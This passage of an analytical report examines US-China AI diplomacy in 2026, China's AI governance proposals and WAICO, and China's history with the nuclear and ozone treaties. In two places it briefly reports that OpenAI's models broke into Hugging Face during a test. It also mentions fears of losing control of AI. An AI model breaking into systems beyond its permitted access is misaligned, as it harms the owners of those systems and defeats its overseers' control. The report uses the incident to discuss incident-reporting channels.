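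Trump, not Xi, publicly opposed limits. Two days before they met, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. On the morning of the meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. He added that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Later that day, standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as a sign that Xi was open to setting some boundaries.

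Xi had not contradicted Trump, though. An AI can become more capable very quickly while its developers still believe they control it, so a government can support human control without wanting anyone to slow down.

China published its readout of the talks first. According to the readout, Xi said that the two countries could compete in AI but cooperate even more, and should learn from each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The last phrase could easily refer to export controls, but he did not name them. The readout also reports that Trump said AI "concerns the future of humanity" and called for more cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with his post that morning. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had still not published its own readout the next morning. A government's summary of what the other side said is weaker evidence than its summary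 of its own position, particularly when the other side has published nothing to compare it with.

The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China published a list of results the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the agreement, quotes both texts, which match closely but use different names for the technology. Both announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House used the terms "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese government used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The next exchange was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

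The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The state broadcaster's version of the Chinese list, CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), doesn't include this agreement among its eight results and uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI throughout. The difference matters little for a channel for reporting accidents, since both governments seem to mean AI in general. It would matter much more in a treaty against superintelligence, because American officials would already be using nearly the same term for ordinary chatbots.

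Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be to count, or what one government would tell the other. The texts also place no duty on companies, although a government may learn of an accident only if the company involved reports it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, American officials could not have warned anyone until they knew about it.

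The Chinese list does not mention chip controls. It ends with a promise by the two armed forces to sign a memorandum soon on preventing crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported this promise. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an AI accident that looked like a military cyberattack might require both.

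### How far each government wanted the dialogue to go

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, quickly set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI.

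Chinese commentators hoped for roughly what Kratsios was trying to prevent. In *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展*, a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, Guo Yan (2026) wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to improve risk assessment and build global rules. Guo welcomed the dialogue warmly but objected to technology and trade barriers, arguing that they would raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. Like the commerce ministry in October, Guo treated the controls as an obstacle to working together on AI but not as a reason to stop talking.

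Diao Daming of Renmin University went a little further on state radio. In *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), a transcript of several scholars' comments on the summit, he said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to manage the "pace and direction" (节奏和方向) of AI development. His comments came less than two weeks after the foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on pacing by warning against "fear-mongering". Diao does not speak for the government, and he may have meant only orderly progress. Even so, a state broadcaster aired the idea that the two countries should manage the pace of AI together when it did not come from an American company that wanted to keep China behind.

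Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to the news report that quoted the two texts, while Chinese state media said that such fears served the United States. They can't both be right about the same proposal, but each government may sincerely believe that a limit would help its rival. If so, neither wants to be the first to accept one.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

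Bessent described practical plans for the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

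Six days later, and three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new measures covered overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting there had been one of their main ways around the earlier rules.

Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting on 19 November to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but did not say what he meant by it. He still rejected global AI regulation that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These positions are compatible if he wanted an arrangement between the two leaders but no wider system of rules.

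Bessent gave the fullest American account on television the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would require a human to be involved when a single drone chooses a target, but the last would let the drone choose alone, provided that a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

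China's official readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), covers AI much more briefly and does not mention weapons. Its one sentence on AI is from Xi's remarks, in which he said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The only new agreement the readout attributes to both leaders is to write an action plan for stable relations. It does not mention guardrails or whether the round of the AI dialogue due that month had taken place.

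In the same readout, Trump asks for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能, a literal translation of his term "super intelligence". Xi's sentence uses 人工智能, the normal word for AI. A Chinese reader who didn't know about the American renaming might think Trump had proposed developing superintelligence together.

China's silence about the military agreement has several possible explanations. Bessent may have described a loose exchange of views as an agreement. Or Xi may have agreed in general terms, and Chinese officials may have held off publishing those terms until their armed forces had considered them. China did publish the nuclear commitment in 2024, so its silence this time is a reason to be cautious about Bessent's version. He may still be right, because readouts of long meetings leave out a great deal.

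Chip controls are also missing from the Chinese readout, unless Xi meant his general request that each side address the other's economic concerns to include them. They remained in dispute after the meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that Washington had curtailed remote access to chips. He insisted that human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

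### Why China accepted these steps

| Meeting | What the governments agreed | Whom it bound | Limit on the pace of AI | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No new commitments | Nobody | None | China protested against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, politically but not legally | None | Xi criticized "small yard, high fence" |
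| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | Both governments | None | Not in the White House fact sheet or China's announcement of the talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments, but not companies | None | Not in China's list of results, though Xi reportedly asked for looser controls |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimum guardrails and human involvement in military decisions, neither of them in China's readout | Both governments, if these reports are right | None | Not named in China's readout, and still in dispute |

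Every commitment in the table applied equally to both countries and required neither to give up a model or a chip. A worldwide slowdown would be different, because it would take away China's chance to catch up. The leaders had added the word "reciprocity" (对等) to their description of the relationship. Diao explained it as a balance of rights and duties in which one side can't take all the rights and leave the duties to the other. By that standard, the same rule for both countries might still be unfair if one gained much more from it.

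Xi's agreement with an American president also gives Chinese officials permission to cooperate, which an essay by Amodei never could. According to the Shenzhen readout, Xi called diplomacy between the two leaders irreplaceable and wanted officials on both sides to carry out what the leaders had agreed. China also takes part in meetings between presidents as an equal, while Amodei openly assumed in his proposal that it would stay behind.

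These explanations are hard to separate, because most of the agreements set equal terms, required little of either side and were made by the leaders themselves. China's hesitation over the H200 chips is some evidence that it cares about equal terms even when unequal ones would help it catch up, though it also had its own chip industry to protect.

None of the published texts contains an American offer to slow down, so it would go too far to say that China's government has rejected one. The rejections came from Chinese commentators replying to American companies, and the foreign ministry avoided the question. Xi could speak about human control in September without much risk that Trump would ask him to give up much. Nobody knows how Xi would have answered if Trump had proposed that both countries delay their next models by six months.

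The meetings show that chip controls have not stopped China from accepting agreements that require little of it. In 2024 it brought up the controls at both AI meetings, and in 2026 it mostly left them out of the published texts on AI, even when Washington tightened them three days before a summit. China might have been protecting the trade truce, or it might have moved its complaints to the trade negotiations, where it could bargain with rare earths. Either reason could disappear if a proposed agreement required China to limit its best models while the controls stayed in force.

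### Whether the talks are only symbolic

Skeptics can point to how little the governments have done. The Geneva talks led to no second meeting under Biden, and Trump's administration had to start again. The two governments have published neither a definition of an incident for the incident channel nor a shared account of what they agreed in Shenzhen. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists at a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, had already called the promise of the channels announced in May "uncertain". Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that the two countries faced a shared risk but that competition might hinder cooperation.

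A communication channel also works only if both sides answer, and China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI incident could be harder to discuss than the balloon incident, because a government that reported one might reveal a weakness in its networks or the abilities of a secret model. The first government to send an alert would also be admitting that its own safeguards had failed.

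Supporters reasonably answer that a more ambitious agreement would need many of the same things. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a dangerous event, compare how they test models, and know whom to call. If an American model broke into a Chinese government network during a test, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack by the National Security Agency. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation even if neither country agreed to slow down.

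The incident channel would help less with verification. Under the arrangement announced in September, each government decides what to report about itself, but a pause would require each to detect what the other was hiding. According to Roytburg, Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council the day before Trump and Xi met that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Trump and Xi instead agreed to alerts first, probably because alerts were the easiest part.

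The Cold War gives both sides of this argument some support. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The hotline may have helped a little, but the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had badly frightened both governments and could explain the hotline and the test ban equally well. The United States and China have not had a comparable scare over AI.

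Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two countries agreed on a definition of an AI incident, or exchanged testing methods for the first time, that would support the more hopeful view. Neither step would require either country to slow its AI development.

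## China's own proposals for governing AI worldwide

China has also made its own proposals for governing AI worldwide, on terms it chose itself. It published a statement of principles in October 2023 and a longer action plan in July 2025. In July 2026, Xi gave a major speech on the subject, and China founded an international organization for AI. If Beijing wanted every country to slow down, it could have used any of these to ask for that.

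### The principles, the plan and the speech

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road program, through which China builds infrastructure abroad. Days later China's ambassador sent it to the UN secretary-general, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also proposes testing AI according to its level of risk.

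The same document opposes forming "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but Washington had extended its chip controls that month, so most readers would have understood that China meant the United States.

Both themes were weaker in 2025. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points. The first four promote AI through "bold experimentation", wider use in industry and faster construction of data centers. Safety comes tenth, with proposals for risk assessment, emergency response and ways to trace misuse. The plan promises "controllability" but never mentions human control or the loss of it. On American restrictions, it only calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

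Xi returned to both themes in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he made risk the second of his four main points and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Near the end he said governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

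In a DigiChina forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the phrase in January, but about future technologies in general. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", but Arcesati noted that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is harder to read that way. Arcesati still wasn't sure that Xi shared foreign safety researchers' worry that an AI might pursue aims its developers never intended.

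Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the prominence of safety in the speech was new. Earlier speeches by Chinese leaders had usually put safety last or mentioned it only briefly. Lu believed Beijing had seen dangerous models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took the problem more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Lu also thought a country seeking to lead has to engage with what worries everyone else, so the change could be partly for show.

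### The objection to "overstretching"

The Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) interpreted the remark about overstretching as repeating China's objections to American curbs on sharing technology. The commerce ministry made the same complaint in October about the ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies. Chinese officials use this complaint to say that Washington restricts ordinary commerce and calls it a security measure.

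Xi's complaint implies that some security measures are legitimate, but he didn't say how to identify them. Chinese officials also use the concept of national security broadly. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI governance as part of national security, and in the month of Xi's speech Chinese regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. If they had imposed them, an American company that lost access could have made the same complaint about Beijing. The objection is therefore more convincing against a particular measure, such as the ban on DeepSeek, than as a general principle.

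Chinese officials also object to any one country dominating AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in June 2026 that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", as China Daily (2026) reported, and Xi said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Taken literally, these objections would apply to Chinese dominance as much as to American dominance, but China gives up little by making them while it is behind.

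### Equal rights to develop

In the 2023 Initiative, China claimed that every country, whatever its size or social system, has "equal rights to develop and use AI". This claim explains how Xi could warn about loss of control and attack American restrictions in consecutive sentences. If every country has a right to develop AI, governments have to keep it safe enough for everyone to use, and none may use safety as a reason to withhold it from others. Xi warned that leaving poorer countries behind could create a "new historical injustice".

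Open-weight models are the main practical means of sharing. A country that can't train a frontier model can download a Chinese one. China encouraged open-source AI in both the Initiative and the speech. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and centers for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. On the same day, Chinese ministries issued an action plan with measures in eight areas, including better access to data and computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

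The training places are a modest offer, at about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. The open models are worth much more, both to the countries that receive them and to China. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that the models' popularity gave China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially while cheap and open American alternatives were lacking.

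Sharing models this way conflicts with keeping AI under control, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been released. The 2025 plan seems to have been written with this problem in mind, because it calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology. It doesn't say who would decide what is sensitive. If each government decides for itself, Washington can call its best chips sensitive, which is roughly what it has done since 2022.

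### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

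SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the first 37 countries. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. In 2023 China supported talks within the UN framework on an institution to govern AI. WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

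Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO's council makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. The council tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. At least two-thirds of all members must take part. With 38 members, a decision could therefore pass with 18 votes if 26 countries took part. Nothing in the rules as Magliveras describes them gives China a veto. The organization may deal only with civilian AI, and a member can leave on a year's notice.

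The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China was the first to ratify, on 6 November, when its legislature approved the agreement (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). Magliveras worried that if few other countries ratified it, an organization meant to be global would start with three members.

One of WAICO's four purposes is to address the risks of AI jointly, but its functions are mostly about spreading the technology. It is to train people, support open-source projects, coordinate rules and technical standards, and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. Magliveras lists no power to inspect a laboratory or limit a training run, but he thinks WAICO could eventually adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty.

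Chinese officials presented the organization very differently to countries that might join. Three days after the signing, Xinhua listed the organization's three priorities as helping countries build up their AI, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. It added that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording allows for necessary constraints, but an organization that planned to impose them would probably not recruit members this way.

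WAICO would also be a strange place to agree on a slowdown, because China is the only member with companies near the frontier. A WAICO limit on frontier training would bind Chinese developers but not American ones, so even a Chinese government that badly wanted a slowdown would have to seek it elsewhere.

### Limits that China has endorsed

China has endorsed stronger warnings about AI in forums that include Western countries. In July 2023, at the UN Security Council meeting where Zeng Yi warned of human extinction, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. He also accused some developed countries of obstructing others in pursuit of technological hegemony, so China was already raising both safety and obstruction before the Initiative. That November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognized that the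 most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because people might fail to control them.

The chair's statement from the 2026 Shanghai conference where Xi spoke is less dramatic. It urges countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). A host country can issue such a statement without anyone else signing it.

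| Date and place | What China endorsed | Force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, UN Security Council | People must be able to stop AI at critical moments | An ambassador's speech |
| October 2023, Global AI Governance Initiative | Human control, and testing by level of risk | China's own proposal, with no obligations |
| November 2023, Bletchley Declaration | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | Signed with the United States and others, not legally binding |
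| November 2024, Lima | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed by both presidents, not legally binding |
| July 2025, Action Plan | Risk assessment, emergency response and traceability | China's own proposal, with no obligations |
| July 2026, Xi's speech | Measures to prevent loss of control | Political authority over Chinese officials |
| July 2026, WAICO agreement | Joint work on the risks of civilian AI | A treaty that China has ratified, with no limit on training |

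The Lima commitment is the only one in the table that rules out a particular use of AI, and it does not affect how anyone trains a model. The WAICO agreement is the most binding text, but it is among those that cover catastrophe the least.

### American suspicion of China's proposals

Some American analysts distrust these proposals, much as Chinese commentators distrust Anthropic's. In May 2026, two months before WAICO's founding, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of China's approach to regulation would help Chinese companies export their models while imposing "costs, friction, and political dilemmas" on American companies. In *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment the same day, Basu (2026) described a broader effort to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. Schaefer called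 WAICO a bid to compete with the United States and a way to move poorer countries onto Chinese technology.

Chinese suspicion of American proposals was strongest where the United States would give up little, was also trying to hold China back, and would probably not have wanted the same rule if China had been ahead. China's own proposals can be judged by the same three criteria.

China would give up very little under these proposals. Its companies already publish open-weight models, and an end to "technology barriers" would bring it more chips. China has offered nothing for Moonshot or DeepSeek comparable to Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic before any other company had to. Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference, so delegates heard about the risks of AI while a Chinese company advertised its progress.

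China also weakened its own case by banning mineral exports to the United States 14 months after the Initiative condemned unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

The charge that China wants influence is well founded, but it is a mild one. Governments rarely set up international organizations in their own cities for any other reason, and Washington was building its own group of AI suppliers, Pax Silica, at about the same time. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, pointed out that China's promises of equality and respect for diversity may matter more to countries without frontier laboratories than to skeptics in Washington. But she doubted that China would keep those promises when they conflicted with its politics. For example, Beijing is unlikely to support Taiwan's effort to build a language model on local data, which is meant to reduce Taiwan's dependence on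 Chinese models.

There is much less evidence that China is trying to slow American laboratories. None of the proposals would stop an American company from training a model, and most of them call for more data centers and fewer barriers. The harm that Wong and Fedasiuk describe is commercial. An American company might have to meet Chinese-inspired standards to sell its models in Indonesia, as it already has to meet the European Union's AI Act to sell them in France. This could reduce the company's revenue, but it would be a very indirect way to slow American research.

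Chinese regulators had included loss of control in a framework for their own companies by September 2024, so the safety language is probably not meant only for foreign audiences. An American who treats Chinese warnings as propaganda and Chinese silence as recklessness makes the same mistake as Qi in the *Global Times*, because nothing China said could then count in its favor.

### What the proposals would require of Chinese laboratories

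Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control would be very strict if anyone enforced it literally. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that no lab has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning its systems. A government that insisted on proof of control would have to stop its companies from training much more capable models until someone solved that problem.

None of China's proposals defines control over AI, names a level of capability that would trigger a stop, or gives an authority the power to order one. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for countries to proceed gradually, by consensus, and with "full respect for differences in policies and practices", so each government could decide for itself what control required.

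The speech may still lead to stricter rules in China. Schaefer expected more testing of models before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. That could delay a product by weeks or months, but a company can train its next model while regulators test the current one. Lu noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models, and was unsure whether the government would act on the speech.

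Even if Beijing held back a powerful open-weight model, foreigners would have to work out why. Arcesati thought the limits on foreign access reported in July could come from real concern about safety or from a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home. A limit on training would be clearer evidence of concern about safety, because China would be giving up capability it could otherwise have kept for itself.

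Xi's speech could still matter in a future negotiation. Chinese diplomats could cite his remarks on preventing loss of control to justify accepting a limit on superintelligence, or his remarks on overstretching national security to justify refusing one.

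## Two earlier treaties China refused and later joined: nuclear non-proliferation and ozone

China denounced the treaties on nuclear weapons in the 1960s and stayed out of the agreement to protect the ozone layer in the late 1980s. It objected on similar grounds both times, saying that countries that already had what they needed were writing rules that would make it harder for others to catch up. By March 1992 it had joined both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone. These decisions bound the Chinese state, so they are better evidence than speeches of what brings Beijing into an agreement, though neither case closely resembles a limit on superintelligence.

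### "A big fraud"

American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. China had been working on a bomb since 1955 but had not yet tested one. On 31 July its government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world".

In China's view, the three powers were trying to stop others from following them. They had tested in the atmosphere for years and could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, which are harder for a country just starting out. The rule was the same for everyone but put a greater burden on a country that had not tested yet. Xin Qiang of Fudan University made much the same argument about AI in September 2026.

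China also made a counter-offer, proposing that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons, stop every kind of nuclear test and dismantle their military bases abroad. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the proposal in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, a later summary that leaves out China's attack on the treaty. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to other heads of government in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963). China risked little, because the United States was not going to close its bases in Europe and Japan during the Cold War. The offer let China oppose a limited treaty without defending nuclear weapons. If Beijing ever called for a total ban on dangerous AI, other governments would have reason to ask whether it expected anyone to accept.

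Washington denied plotting with Moscow against China, as The Press' *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* (1963) reported that August. The denial was not quite honest, because ten days before the negotiators finished, President Kennedy had told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev showed little interest. Chinese leaders were right about this American motive but wrong to treat it as the only one, since Kennedy also had reasons for the treaty unrelated to China, including public alarm about radioactive fallout.

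The Soviet government argued that two or three bombs would exhaust China's economy without solving its problem, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. By China's account, Moscow had backed out four years earlier of an agreement to help it build a bomb, so this argument was unlikely to persuade anyone in Beijing.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, said that China wanted to break the nuclear monopoly, and complained of the existing powers: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since agreeing to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

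The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but they had to promise not to help others get them and to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any. *People's Daily* called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

China's test in 1964 had put it on the favored side of that line. The treaty would have let it keep its bombs, with no limit on their number, but China still refused to sign. In 1968 China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and on bad terms with both superpowers, and it would not take its seat at the United Nations for another three years. Sha Zukang, who later became China's chief arms control negotiator, recalled the attitude in Heilmann's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). Other countries had concluded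 these agreements without China, he said, so "Why should we join?"

### Why China joined in 1992

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992, more than 27 years after its first nuclear test. Because it already had nuclear weapons, joining meant giving up little, and by the late 1980s some Chinese officials had noticed that China had already made most of the treaty's commitments separately. But already having the weapons can't explain why China waited so long to join.

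India's case suggests that China joined partly because the treaty recognized it as a nuclear power and let it keep its weapons. India's leaders also called the treaty discriminatory, but India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state. It would have to give up its weapons to join, and it is still outside the treaty.

China's foreign relations changed a great deal between 1968 and 1992. Sha told Heilmann that Deng Xiaoping's opening of the country gave it relations with practically all the major powers and changed its approach to their treaties. In 1984, when it wanted to buy American reactors, China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Late in the decade Washington and Moscow began to cut their own arsenals, which made it harder to say that they wanted restraint only from others. By then, many developing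 countries had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) emphasizes China's rising status and the value of arms control in dealing with other major powers.

The timing probably had more to do with the killing of demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, after which Western governments and Japan kept their distance. In June 1991 France said it would join, which would have left China as the only recognized nuclear power outside the treaty. That August Premier Li Peng announced China's decision to join to the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu. No other major industrialized democracy had sent its head of government to Beijing since the killings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. China attached no conditions. *27 years on, China is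 still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article from China's state broadcaster CGTN, says instead that China came to see the treaty as good for peace and development.

A third explanation, fear of proliferation, is only partly convincing. Chinese leaders worried in the early 1970s that Japan would build a bomb, and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya for help. But in the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan a weapon design and highly enriched uranium. Chinese leaders evidently worried more about a rival getting the bomb than about proliferation in general.

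These explanations are compatible. China could accept membership because it was recognized as a nuclear power, better relations with other countries made joining attractive, and isolation after 1989 made it urgent.

After joining the non-proliferation treaty, China helped make it permanent. In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. By Sha's account, his government settled on 25 years just before the conference in New York, and he persuaded it to support an indefinite extension instead. He argued that many developing countries already supported an indefinite extension and that China should not work against them. He also warned that a 25-year limit would encourage other countries to prepare weapons for when the treaty expired, and that proliferation was "certainly not" in the interest of a state that already had them. Sha was speaking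 21 years later and gives himself the leading role, but the second argument is what one would expect from a country that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is in some ways closer to a limit on AI, because China accepted a ban on nuclear testing while it was behind the United States. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China fewer than 50. Each test provides data for designing smaller and more reliable warheads, and a country that has done many tests can rely more on computer simulation, so the ban preserved the American advantage.

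China finished its own nuclear tests before signing the test ban treaty. The formal negotiations ran from January 1994 to August 1996, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and China kept testing during them. It conducted its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day, in a statement the IAEA circulated as *Communication of 1 August 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1996). China signed the treaty in September and was the second country to do so, after the United States.

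An agreement to stop training at a known date would give AI developers in both countries the same reason to hurry. A few extra nuclear tests in 1996 did not defeat the purpose of the test ban, but a rush to train the most powerful model possible before a deadline could produce the superintelligence the agreement was meant to prevent.

China has not ratified the test ban. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and the treaty cannot take effect until both countries and seven others ratify it. Sha told Heilmann that it was being enforced in practice anyway, through stations that detect explosions worldwide, including 12 in China. China has announced no test since 1996. It seems willing to observe a limit alongside the United States without accepting a legal duty that the United States has not accepted.

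### Ozone, and the price of joining

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join.

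At a conference of 124 nations in London in March 1989, they asked industrialized countries to set up a fund to help them switch to more expensive substitutes, and indicated that it would be difficult to sign until this happened, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. Their grievance was partly fair, because rich countries had released most of the CFCs already in the air and were now asking countries where few families owned a refrigerator to pay more for one.

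The members gave them most of what they wanted in June 1990. According to Dialogue Earth, developed countries would eliminate CFCs in the 1990s and pay into a fund to help developing countries do the same ten years later. The fund started at $160 million for three years, with more to come if large countries such as China and India joined.

China ratified the new terms on 14 June 1991, according to *The 1992 Copenhagen Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a Hong Kong government note. Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament, reports that the members met later that month, welcomed China's announcement that it would join and raised the fund to $200 million.

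China also turned toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty that summer, so its wish to end its isolation could explain both decisions, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for ozone. China had said what payment it wanted three months before the killings of June 1989, and it joined after other countries agreed to pay. India, which was not isolated in this way, accepted the same deal in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave any country that hoped to export refrigerators another reason to join.

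The money was slow to arrive, and at the members' meeting in November 1992 a speaker complained that a great many countries had not paid their contributions, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. China stayed in the treaty anyway and later received more from the fund than any other country. It ended nearly all CFC production in 2007, about two and a half years before its deadline.

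Negotiators used the same formula in 2016 for HFCs, climate-warming gases that had replaced many of the older chemicals. Under the resulting Kigali Amendment, developed countries had to begin their cuts by 2019 and reach 15% of their baseline by 2036, while developing countries started after a grace period (Sun and Ferris 2018, *The Kigali Amendment's and China's Critical Roles in Evolving the Montreal Protocol*). China accepted the amendment in 2021.

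### The missing CFC-11

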